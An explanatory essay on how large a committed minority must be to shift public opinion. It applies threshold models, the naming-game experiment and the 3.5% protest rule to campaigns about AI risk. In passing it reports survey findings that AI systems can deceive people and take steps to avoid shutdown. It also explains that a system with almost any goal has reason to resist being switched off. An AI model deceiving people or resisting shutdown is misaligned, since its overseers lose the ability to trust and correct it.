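Experiments on messages measure how people respond when they read a text alone. In ordinary life people also watch one another, and many take a position in public only after enough others have. A campaign might therefore succeed by persuading only a minority, if that minority is large enough for the rest to follow. The figures 3.5%, 10% and 25% are all widely cited for how large it must be.

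The critical mass is the share of a group that a minority must exceed for its behavior to spread to most of the rest. Much of the research on it concerns committed minorities, whose members hold their position against the majority. The 3.5% figure comes from the history of campaigns against governments, the 10% figure from a mathematical model, and the 25% figure from an online game that paid players to agree with each other.

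### Why the average is a poor guide

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how one person's action can set off another's. He considered decisions with two options, such as joining a strike or staying at work, where the benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have already acted. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Two people can have the same threshold for different reasons, since one may care more about the cause while the other has less to lose.

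Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

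If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The replacement raises the average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51 and reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one.

The general rule is short. If *F*(*x*) is the share of people with a threshold of *x* or less, and *r* is the share acting now, then the share acting next is

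*r*(next) = *F*(*r*).

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because nobody who is still waiting has seen enough others act.

Granovetter's result doesn't depend on each person having a different threshold. He also modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and changed only how widely the thresholds varied. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. Just beyond that point, it jumped to nearly 100. So if a survey found that people would, on average, speak up about a danger once a quarter of others had, that average would be consistent with either a few people or nearly everyone speaking up.

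Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a large city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. In 37% of those crowds nobody is willing to start, and in another 14% one person starts and nobody follows. About half of the crowds therefore have at most one rioter, even though they all come from the same population. Two towns with identical opinions about a data center could likewise see very different protests.

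### The model behind 10%

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) models a population in which everyone holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step a random speaker voices an opinion to a random listener. If the listener doesn't hold that opinion, they add it. If they already hold it, both speaker and listener keep only that opinion. At the start everyone holds B except a committed group that holds A and never changes.

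Someone who holds B has to hear A twice to convert. After the first time, they hold both opinions, and a conversation about B may remove A before they hear it again. When the committed group is small, most people who pick up A lose it this way. As the group grows, more of them hear A again before losing it, and then they start to repeat it themselves.

Solving the paper's equations for a very large population gives these long-run shares:

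| Committed to A | Hold only B | Hold both | Converted to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 6% | 1% |
| 9% | 74% | 12% | 5% |
| Just under 9.8% | 65% | 16% | 10% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

A minority goes from winning a small following to winning over everyone as its share of the population rises from 9% to 10%. The exact threshold is 9.789%, usually rounded to 10%. Above it, the time to reach agreement grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a country of 300 million would take about three times as long as a town of 1,000. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait, and in a whole country the majority opinion would in practice last forever.

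The threshold depends on the generous assumptions that everyone outside the committed group is open to persuasion, nobody is committed to B, and changing one's mind is easy. Xie and colleagues say the model suits opinions that people can switch easily. Their historical example, the American civil rights movement, doesn't support their case. They say the movement began soon after the Black share of the population passed 10%, but that share counts everyone in a demographic group, whether or not they campaigned, and it had also been above 10% in 1900.

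Other models of this kind give similar figures when people mix freely. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of the field, also puts the threshold at around 10%. But the figure changes when the modeled population is more realistic. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) models a population in which some people communicate much more than others. A committed group made up of the most communicative people needed only about a tenth as many members as one chosen at random. Dividing the population into partisan communities, however, made the consensus harder to overturn.

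The influence of a minority may also depend on timing. *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012) describes a model in which a committed minority has almost no influence while agreement is strong, but can win over the whole network when agreement breaks down. This resembles the hope that a focusing event will give a prepared group the chance to change majority opinion. The model shows that this idea is coherent, but it can't show whether a particular AI incident would weaken people's existing opinions enough.

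### The experiment behind 25%

The 25% figure has better support because it comes from an experiment with people. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 subjects online and put them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, and both partners saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Subjects saw only their own and their partner's choice, but every group soon settled on one name.

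The researchers then added a committed minority, people working for them who always used a different name. In groups where this minority was below 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using that name by the final round. Where it was between 25% and 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted the name. With a minority of 31%, all of them did. In one pair of groups, the minority failed in one group and succeeded in the other, which had one more committed member.

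Memory explains why a minority of a quarter can be enough. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the results, players pick whichever name their recent experience suggests will match. Players behaved as though they remembered the last 9 to 13 rounds, and with a memory of that length the model correctly predicted 80% of their choices.

A player who remembers 12 rounds has a clear reason to switch once at least seven of the last 12 partners have used the new name. If only the committed minority uses it, the chance that a player has met at least seven such partners at any moment is about 0.07% when the minority is 15% of the group, 0.5% when it is 21% and 1.4% when it is 25%. Those chances are small, but the game has many rounds, and each player who switches makes others more likely to switch.

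With a memory of only five rounds, three out of five would be enough, and a 25% minority would produce that about 10% of the time. The critical mass therefore rises with memory length, although in simulations it stayed well below half even when players remembered more than 100 rounds. People who have used AI for years without harm may be more like players with long memories.

The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist among people who want to coordinate, but it gives only a rough estimate of this one. It used just ten groups, and the largest minority that failed was 21% while the smallest that succeeded was 25%. Centola and colleagues write that 25% is "not expected to be a universal value" and that other settings could have other thresholds. They also note that people in real life can be attached to the status quo. When they simulated players with a bias toward the established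 name, the minority had to be only slightly larger. But those simulated players still wanted to match their partners, and this is where the game least resembles an argument about politics.

### What a review of many studies adds

*The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on how minorities change norms. The average tipping point was 24% of the population in models and 27% in experiments, with a range from 10% to 43%. Both averages are close to 25%, but there are three reasons to be cautious about treating them as strong confirmation of that figure.

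The quantitative part of the review covers cases where a minority position became the majority one. These cases can suggest how large successful minorities tend to be, but not how likely a minority of that size is to succeed. Everall and colleagues say that their results show the potential for rapid change but don't mean it is inevitable, and that tipping points may not exist in some circumstances.

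Second, the review cites both Xie's and Centola's work as evidence of tipping, so its averages are not a fully independent check on their results.

Third, the review defines the tipping threshold as the share of adopters when adoption is accelerating fastest. On a logistic curve, the S-shape typical of news that spreads by conversation, that moment always comes at 21%. A logistic curve has no critical mass, because it rises from any starting point, however small. A measured threshold in the low twenties can therefore come from growth that would have continued anyway. The review's threshold also includes everyone who has adopted so far, while Xie and Centola counted only people committed from the start.

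The review's distinction between simple and complex contagion is more useful to campaigners. In simple contagion, one exposure is enough, as when somebody hears a piece of news, while in complex contagion people usually need to see several others adopt a behavior before they do. Awareness of a risk probably spreads by simple contagion and public action by complex contagion, so rapid growth in awareness is weak evidence that action will follow.

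Everall and colleagues therefore recommend building support inside close-knit communities. Suppose 1% of a country is committed to a cause. If these people are spread evenly, they make up 1% of every town and workplace, which is below all the thresholds for committed minorities. If they all belong to communities that hold 4% of the population, they make up a quarter of those communities.

### What the 3.5% rule counts

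The smallest figure, 3.5% of the population, comes from research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. In popular accounts it became close to a guarantee. *The '3.5% rule'* (Robson, 2019) reported that protests of that size had never failed to bring about change. An organizer quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) called the number "kind of a golden rule" among activists.

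The original data covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win territorial independence. To measure participation, the researchers estimated how many people took part in a campaign's largest single event, usually a mass demonstration. They didn't add up attendance over the whole campaign or count people who supported it from home, according to an overview by the Commons Library, an online library for activists.

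Reaching 3.5% therefore takes extraordinary effort. In the United States, it would mean about 12 million people at one peak event. The "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025 were among the largest in the country's history. Chenoweth's team estimates that 2 million to 4.8 million people took part, or 0.6% to 1.4% of the population, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. In Britain, 3.5% would be about 2.4 million people, compared with the roughly 300 who marched over AI in London in February 2026.

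Mobilizing 3.5% of the population is neither sufficient nor necessary for a movement to succeed. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth reports that a nonviolent movement in Bahrain failed decisively between 2011 and 2014, despite peak participation of more than 6% of the population. Brunei is sometimes counted as a second exception. Both countries were small monarchies with a powerful foreign ally, Saudi Arabia for Bahrain and Britain for Brunei.

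In Chenoweth's data, nearly every nonviolent mass movement that reached 3.5% participation succeeded, but most successful movements never reached that level. People easily get this backwards, and the Harvard Kennedy School's own article describes the rule as the observation that most successful movements did reach 3.5%.

A large crowd may also be more a result of a campaign's success than its cause. Chenoweth lists momentum, organization and strategic leadership as likely to be as important as numbers, and says they often come before a crowd of that size. When millions of people protest, many more usually sympathize at home. A campaign that gathered 3.5% of the population without that wider support would match the successful campaigns in size but lack much of what made them succeed. The campaigns in the original data also predate the rule, so nobody knows whether it will hold for groups that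 deliberately aim for 3.5%.

Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, criticizes the climate movement Extinction Rebellion for adopting the 3.5% rule as part of its strategy, because the data came from campaigns against autocrats and occupiers and the movement works mostly in liberal democracies. Matthews, who belongs to the movement, argues that this mistake led it to concentrate on mass disruption in capital cities and neglect methods that might work better. The objection also applies to AI safety. A dictator can fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying, but a law on AI needs legislators to write it, vote for it and keep it in force after the protests end.

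### What happens when the other side is committed too

Neither the 10% model nor the 25% experiment included committed opponents. Xie and colleagues mention earlier models with stubborn people on both sides, but theirs has them on only one. Their equations can be extended to cover the other case. Let *c* be the share committed to the new opinion and *d* the share committed to the old one. Let *X* be everyone who holds only the new opinion, *Y* everyone who holds only the old one and *M* everyone who holds both, with the committed people included in *X* and *Y*. Once the shares stop changing,

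*M* = *X*(1 − *X* − *d*)/(1 + *d*/2) = *Y*(1 − *Y* − *c*)/(1 + *c*/2), and *X* + *Y* + *M* = 1.

The critical mass is the largest value of *c* at which the old majority can still survive. Without opponents, this gives 9.8%, as before. With opponents, it gives the following:

| Committed to the old opinion | Critical mass for the new opinion |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 12.9% |
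| 15% | 15.3% |
| More than 16.2% | None |

A small group of committed opponents raises the threshold only slightly. If 5% of the population is committed to the old opinion, the challengers need 1.3 percentage points more than they would with no committed opponents. But the new opinion no longer wins over everyone. With 13% committed to the new opinion and 10% to the old, about 78% of people end up holding only the new opinion, 13% only the old one, and the rest both.

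Once more than 16.2% are committed to the old opinion, the tipping point disappears. Each new recruit moves the population a little, but no number of recruits sets off a cascade. If 20% are committed on each side, the population settles at 43% for each opinion, with 14% holding both. So in the model, there is no critical mass when each party to a dispute has a large, loyal following. A cascade would be even less likely with real parties, because their supporters talk mostly to each other, and Mistry and colleagues found that divided communities protect an existing consensus.

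For AI safety, the sizes of the two committed groups therefore matter more than whether an opponent exists. Technology companies that oppose regulation may have plenty of money but few supporters who would never change their minds. A president who makes rejecting a slowdown part of his party's identity could create millions of such supporters. The model leaves out money and television, so it can't show how much a well-funded opponent with few committed supporters could achieve.

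### Applying the figures to AI risk

Awareness is the wrong quantity to compare with these thresholds, because people who are aware of AI risk may never mention it to anyone. The Existential Risk Observatory's 34% awareness figure therefore doesn't show that AI risk has passed its tipping point. If awareness were enough, AI risk would have passed the 10% threshold in April 2023, and the rest of the country should have followed long ago.

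How highly people rank AI as an issue is a closer measure of commitment, though still a loose one. In The Argument's June 2026 poll, about 2% of registered voters both thought extinction from AI was likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. Some of them would presumably give way under pressure, and unlike the committed people in the model, few spend their time trying to convert others. The committed minority is therefore probably far below 10%, even before adjusting for opponents.

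The reward for agreement also makes the naming game's result harder to apply to opinions about AI. Players had no reason to prefer one name, and they lost money whenever they disagreed with a stranger. Voters lose nothing by disagreeing with strangers about AI, but they may face disapproval if they disagree with family, colleagues or fellow party members. The pressure to agree is therefore strongest within groups that already think alike, where it can preserve an existing opinion as easily as spread a new one.

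It is also unclear which majority a committed minority would need to convert. Most Americans already say that the government has done too little to regulate AI, but they don't think AI should come before the cost of living. The naming game shows how a group replaces one convention with another, but not how people rank a problem they already acknowledge against others that affect them today.

Researchers also apply the idea to other public risks. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) adds a committed minority to a model linking people's behavior to the climate. As its subtitle says, it offers qualitative insights, which are a sensible aim for work on AI risk too. Models can show that a group's persistence, position and opponents can matter as much as its size, but they can't supply a target percentage for a campaign.

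Granovetter's threshold model fits AI risk best when people must decide whether to act publicly and fear acting alone. A legislator deciding whether to sign a statement about extinction, or an engineer deciding whether to criticize her employer, is in much the same position as a member of the crowd in Granovetter's model. The first signatures are the hardest to get, and each one makes the next less risky. ControlAI's list of more than a hundred British parliamentarians may have grown partly this way, although nobody has published the order in which they signed and their reasons.

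Wide public attention could change everybody's threshold at once. In Granovetter's second crowd, where only one person rioted, lowering every threshold above zero by one would bring in all 100 people. Heads of AI companies may have lowered people's thresholds when they called for a slowdown. Attention can also raise thresholds, as a party leader might do to his own side by mocking the subject. In Granovetter's first crowd, where everyone rioted, raising every threshold by one would leave nobody willing to start. Without knowing how the thresholds are distributed, campaigners can't tell whether such a change will have a large effect or none.

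The committed minorities in these studies didn't have to understand their cause. In the experiment by Centola and colleagues, they only had to keep typing the same name. Someone who warns about AI has to explain why the danger is real, often to a listener who has heard a confident reply from the other side, and persistence alone won't answer that reply.

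## How many people need to discuss the risk competently

A person can discuss AI risk competently if they can state the claim, the main reason for it and a serious objection to it, and can tell the risk apart from other AI harms.

A competent person might explain the risk this way. Companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and humanity could lose control of them. Developers train these systems instead of writing rules for their behavior, so they can't be sure what goals a system has picked up. A system with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off. But developers may spot dangerous behavior in weaker systems and learn to prevent it before they build stronger ones. The risk of losing control is separate from job losses, which AI can cause while doing exactly what its owners want.

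That takes less than a minute to say and requires no mathematics. People can discuss the risk competently even if they find the objection convincing, but not if they can only compare AI to a film, however terrified they are.

### Self-rated and tested knowledge

Most polls ask people how much they have heard about AI or how much they think they know. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable, up from 64% in 2024. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). People don't answer such questions very consistently. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same people twice, about four months apart, how much they had heard, the correlation between their answers was 0.56.

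People do less well when researchers test their knowledge. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey in which 5,154 adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. About 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but the average score was 48%. Guessing would give about 50% if people had to pick an answer. A shorter version of the test in late 2024 also let people answer "not sure", which lowers scores without showing that they believe anything false.

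People who use AI heavily are much more confident that they understand it, but they know hardly any more about it. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics, and their average score was 49%. Two other surveys show much the same. YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April what "LLM" stands for (large language model, the type of system behind most chatbots). Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analyzed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. One question was what a chatbot does when it answers a prompt (the correct answer was that it guesses which words should come next).

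| Test | All adults | AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 12 statements (Rutgers University) | 48% | 49% of daily users' answers |
| Know what "LLM" stands for (YouGov) | 34% | 41% of daily users |
| Know that a chatbot predicts words (Mishra) | 28% | 27% of regular users |
| Know that AI can make things up (Mishra) | 51% | 49% of users |

Self-ratings are also a poor guide to which individuals know more. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores. The pooled correlation was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. If both measures follow bell curves, the person with the higher self-rating in a pair would also have the higher test score about 52% of the time, or 55% at the top of the interval. The estimate is rough, because all three studies came from one research program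 and covered German-speaking adults, and the largest reports a correlation that doesn't fit its own significance test. Still, it gives no reason to treat Gallup's 70% as a measure of knowledge.

These tests don't measure competent discussion either, since knowing what "LLM" stands for is neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining the risk. The most relevant question in the Searchlight data is how AI systems learn to write. Only 39% chose the right answer, that they read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules for them. If that were true, dangerous behavior would be an ordinary bug that programmers could find and fix, so the third of adults who believe it will have trouble understanding why anyone expects to lose control of AI.

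Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the survey closest to the subject. The firm asked 2,000 adults which of 16 things AI could already do, and classed 24% as having high knowledge (at least 12 correct answers), 61% as moderate and 15% as low. Just under half knew that AI could already deceive people, and fewer knew that it could take steps to avoid being shut down. But choosing an answer from a list is much easier than giving a reason in conversation, so the share of adults who can discuss the risk competently is probably well below 24%. Researchers could measure this share by asking people to explain the claim and the best objection in their own words, then having two readers score each answer without knowing the respondent's opinion.

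### Why most people can rely on others

People have always formed most of their political views with help from others. In *The People's Choice* (1944), Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet followed voters in an Ohio county through the 1940 presidential election. About a fifth were "opinion leaders", people who had recently tried to convince someone of their political ideas or given political advice when asked. These leaders paid more attention to the news than others did and passed on what they learned, a pattern called the two-step flow.

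Katz and Lazarsfeld tested the idea further in *Personal Influence* (1955) by asking about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, whose advice they had taken on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They found opinion leaders at every social level, and a woman whose friends consulted her about films was not especially likely to advise them on politics. A campaign therefore can't assume that a community's best-known figures are the people others ask about AI.

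The two-step flow reduces the number of people who need to be competent, but it depends on the right people becoming opinion leaders. Those who seem most qualified may not be well informed about risk. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 46% of people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of people with low test scores, while respondents overall preferred strict rules. Some of the self-described experts will be real experts who have considered the risk and reject it, but others may just be confident, and a friend asking for advice can't easily tell which.

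The number is also smaller because interest in any subject is concentrated among a few people. Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that most people have stable opinions on only the few subjects they care about. When the same Americans answered a question about government and private industry several times over four years, their answers changed so much that he estimated fewer than a fifth had a real opinion on it and the rest answered almost at random. Each subject does have an issue public, the people who follow it and remember what politicians did. If AI risk has one, competence matters much more among its members than among people who never think about the subject between elections.

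Voters can also choose reasonably without understanding the details. In November 1988, after years of rising rates and a legislative stalemate, Californians voted on five competing insurance initiatives. Campaigns spent over $80 million, according to slides for Lupia and McCubbins' book *Democratic Dilemma* (1998). Voters approved only Proposition 103, which the insurance industry opposed, by about 51% to 49%.

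Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll of 339 voters in Los Angeles County to test what they knew about the initiatives and whether they knew the insurance industry's position. Voters who knew little about the contents but knew the industry's position voted much like well-informed voters. Those who lacked both kinds of knowledge voted differently. A driver who wanted lower premiums could reasonably guess that an initiative the insurers liked would not lower them.

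The sample was small, and Lupia's knowledge scale scored people who skipped questions too high. His comparison also assumes that well-informed voters choose what serves them best. Sekhon, a political scientist at Berkeley, found that poorly informed citizens vote like informed ones in established democracies but not in new ones, so a campaign in a young democracy has less reason to rely on shortcuts.

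The industry shortcut works well for data centers, since residents can see who wants to build one and what the builder stands to gain. It is much less useful for loss of control. The heads of AI companies have called for a slowdown while continuing to build more powerful systems, and a voter could take this as an honest warning that goes against the companies' interests or as an attempt to hold back competitors. In Lupia and McCubbins' general theory, people follow a speaker they believe is knowledgeable and shares their interests. Voters who doubt that company heads share their interests will need to follow someone else, such as university researchers, whom respondents in the Bryson Gillette survey trusted most on AI safety.

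Supporting a law because a trusted scientist does is a shortcut that helps people vote, but it leaves them with nothing to say when a colleague argues that the scientist is wrong. Shortcuts therefore reduce the number of people who need to discuss the risk competently only if most others can still reach someone who can.

### How far a competent minority reaches

A simple model shows how many people a competent minority could reach. Suppose a share *c* of the population is competent and each person talks with *k* others, chosen at random. The chance that one of these contacts is not competent is 1 − *c*, so the chance that none of them is competent is (1 − *c*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of meeting at least one competent person is therefore

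1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*.

| Competent share | 5 contacts | 10 contacts | 20 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

With ten contacts each, a competent minority of 10% reaches nearly two-thirds of people. Coverage in this model rises without a threshold. The first five percentage points of competent people add 40 points of coverage, the next five add 25, and the ten after that add only 24. A tipping point would produce little effect at first and then a sudden jump, as in the naming game when the committed minority reached about 25%.

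People may take an argument seriously only after hearing it from two competent contacts. In that case, coverage falls to 9% when 5% of the population is competent, 26% when 10% is, and 62% when 20% is. The competent minority then has to be larger, but coverage still rises smoothly as it grows. A threshold would appear only if people who heard the argument learned it well enough to pass it on, and did so faster than others forgot it. Few people can repeat both an argument and its best objection after hearing them once.

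Nobody has measured *c* for AI risk. In The Argument's poll of June 2026, about 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. If this group were the issue public and every member were competent, 46% of people with ten contacts would know at least one competent member. If half were competent, the figure would be 26%. These estimates may be too high, because many who prioritize AI are probably thinking about jobs or data centers.

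Real contacts are clustered, which lowers coverage. Suppose the competent 10% all belong to one-fifth of the country's social circles, making up half of each. Nearly everyone in those circles meets a competent person and nobody else does, so coverage falls from 65% to about 20%. In a milder case, where competent people make up 30% of those circles and 5% of the rest, the total is still 10% but coverage is about 52%. A public meeting on AI risk would therefore reach more new people in a town with no competent residents than in a university city that already has thousands, even if fewer people attended.

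The model also leaves out mistaken people. Suppose that 10% of the population is competent and 30% is confident but wrong about how AI works. Ten contacts will include, on average, one competent person and three confidently mistaken ones. Because confidence is such a poor guide to knowledge, a listener may well believe the wrong person.

### Who learns and who speaks

People who can discuss the risk competently are likely to cluster, because some groups learn faster than others. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (1970), Tichenor, Donohue and Olien proposed that when the news covers a subject more, better-educated people learn about it faster, so the "knowledge gap" between them and others grows. Better-educated people already know more, read more easily, and have more friends who discuss such things. In one of the paper's examples, Gallup polls from 1949 to 1965 showed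 the belief that humans would reach the moon spreading among Americans of every level of education, but fastest among those who had been to college.

AI knowledge varies with education and income. In the Rutgers test of late 2024, 29% of people with graduate degrees scored high, compared with 20% of those without a college degree, Schumann reported for the university. So did 27% of people earning more than $100,000 and 19% of those earning less than $25,000. The education gap is larger in the Bryson Gillette survey, where 53% of high scorers had a college education, compared with 22% of low scorers. Age can matter even more. In April 2026, 60% of Generation Z and 18% of baby boomers correctly told YouGov what "LLM" stands for.

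Each of these surveys describes a single moment, so they can't show whether news coverage is widening the gap. Coverage might even narrow it. *Mass Media and the Knowledge Gap* (1975), a follow-up by the same three researchers, found that gaps tended to shrink when a subject caused open conflict in a local community, because people then talked about it across class lines. A dispute over a data center could have this effect, although residents would probably learn more about water and electricity than about loss of control of AI.

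A competent person also has to be willing to speak. In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people constantly judge which opinions are gaining ground and, because they fear isolation, keep quiet when their own seems to be losing. Their silence makes the opinion look rarer than it is, which discourages others who share it from speaking.

In the contact model, if 10% of people can discuss AI risk competently but half of them never mention it, coverage falls from 65% to 40%, the same as if only 5% were competent. If three-quarters never mention it, coverage falls to 22%.

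The evidence for the spiral of silence is weaker than its fame suggests. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018) combined 66 studies and found a correlation of only 0.10 between seeing support for one's opinion and being willing to express it. People may stay silent about AI risk for more ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to spoil a dinner. But they do misjudge what others think. In 2022, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber found that Americans estimated public support for major climate policies at around 40%, when it was between 66% and 80%.

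AI regulation could easily be another issue on which people misjudge what the majority thinks. Rutgers University found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, yet a Republican who hears President Trump resist a slowdown might well assume that most of the party agrees with him. Telling people the true figures is easy and may persuade some who already understand the risk to start talking about it, but it can't make anyone competent to discuss it.

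### When knowledge divides people

Even if more people become competent, they may not agree more. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*, tested 1,540 Americans on basic science and working with numbers. People with higher scores were more divided over climate change, though they should have agreed more if ignorance caused the dispute. Higher scores went with slightly more concern about the climate among people with egalitarian and communal values, and with less concern among people with hierarchical and individualist values.

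Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people gain little from being right about the climate, because one person's belief doesn't affect it, but they can lose friends by disagreeing with their community. People who are good at reasoning use that skill to defend their community's position. The same would apply to AI, since one voter's view of extinction risk has almost no effect on that risk.

The study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it can't show that learning more makes people more polarized. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) also found that educated people were more polarized on some subjects, such as climate change and human evolution, but found little sign of this on nanotechnology and genetically modified food. This suggests that knowledge divides people only after a subject has become a mark of political identity.

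AI may be moving in that direction. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, Rutgers University found, this had changed to 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while overall confidence barely changed. A general increase in knowledge probably wouldn't move the parties in opposite directions by about the same amount, so party cues are a more plausible cause. However, majorities of both parties still wanted strict rules for AI. The Rutgers survey recorded both knowledge and party, so its researchers could check whether the gap between the parties is wider among people with high knowledge scores, as in Kahan's pattern.

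Some advocates expect knowledge to increase concern. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 79% of respondents who scored high on AI knowledge considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and emphasized that respondents with more AI knowledge demanded tighter safeguards. But the test's scoring may partly explain the result. Respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and try to avoid shutdown, and anyone who believes this has more reason to worry. The high scorers were also better educated and richer, which could separately affect their opinions.

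### What people learn by deliberating

In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the method in the 1980s, and organizers have used it more than 150 times in 50 countries, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*. Deliberative polls come closest to testing whether ordinary people can become competent through discussion.

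Results outside AI are encouraging. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five major political issues, as reported in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Compared with a control group, participants from the two parties moved closer together on policy and came to dislike each other less. So well-informed people don't have to divide as they did in Kahan's data. The difference may be that these participants had to explain themselves politely to people who disagreed with them.

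Arnesen, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues ran a deliberative experiment, with a control group, on using AI to help make decisions. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from the university's democracy research center, reports that participants were on the whole more supportive of using AI in specific decisions after learning about those uses. This is compatible with the Future of Life Institute's finding that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards, because people can welcome AI as an aid to decisions and still want strict rules for it. People also learn different things from a briefing on how AI might help than from one on how it can deceive them. A briefing's contents can therefore affect which way opinion moves, so organizers need people on both sides of a dispute to check the briefing.

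More recent deliberations have covered rules for AI. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). In a second project, with companies including Meta and Microsoft, 503 people from the United States and India discussed how AI agents should behave (*Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents*, 2026). These topics are close to daily life and can be discussed with little technical reasoning. Loss of control over advanced AI would be a harder test, because participants would have to weigh arguments about systems that don't exist yet, and experts disagree about the basics.

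Deliberative polls can show how competence affects opinion, but they can't make a whole country competent. If each of the 150 polls had 500 participants, they would have involved 75,000 people. Bringing 10% of American adults to the same level would mean reaching about 27 million. Participants also have moderators, experts and a free weekend, which most conversations about AI lack.

AI systems might make something like deliberation available to many more people, since a chatbot can present a claim and the best objection to it to anyone who asks. The Cosmos Institute proposes judging such conversations by whether the chatbot influences a user's views the way taking part in a deliberative poll on the same topic would have. That standard would be especially hard to meet on AI risk, because the companies that build chatbots have a large financial interest in what their users conclude.

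## What nuclear power, GM food, nanotechnology and climate change show

The public usually forms a view of a new technology without detailed information or the time to study it. Nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food and climate change all grew from specialist subjects into public disputes, and in the early 2000s many scientists expected nanotechnology to follow. Pollsters tracked opinion on all four for years, and their results offer evidence on how attention to a risk rises, how easily people change their minds afterwards, and whether opinion ever shifted suddenly once a certain share of the public had learned the arguments or taken a side.

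### Nuclear power

Nuclear power was fairly popular in the United States at first. In 1976, 48% of Americans favored building more plants and 31% opposed it, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The polling firm Harris asked about new plants both before and after the accident, starting in 1975. The table shows supporters' lead over opponents in those polls, taken from Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*.

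| Harris poll | Lead for building more plants |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after the accident | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Support fell while the accident was in the news, recovered as coverage faded, and fell again when a presidential commission published its findings in late October. By January, supporters had regained a little under half of their lost lead.

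Beliefs about safety changed much less. A week after the accident, 67% of Americans told Harris that nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe, up from 64% the previous October. The share who said "not so safe" also rose, from 28% to 30%. Both could rise because the accident gave some undecided people an opinion, which cut the share without an answer from about 8% to 3%. Resources suggests that the accident supported both sides. Critics thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe, and defenders pointed out that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt.

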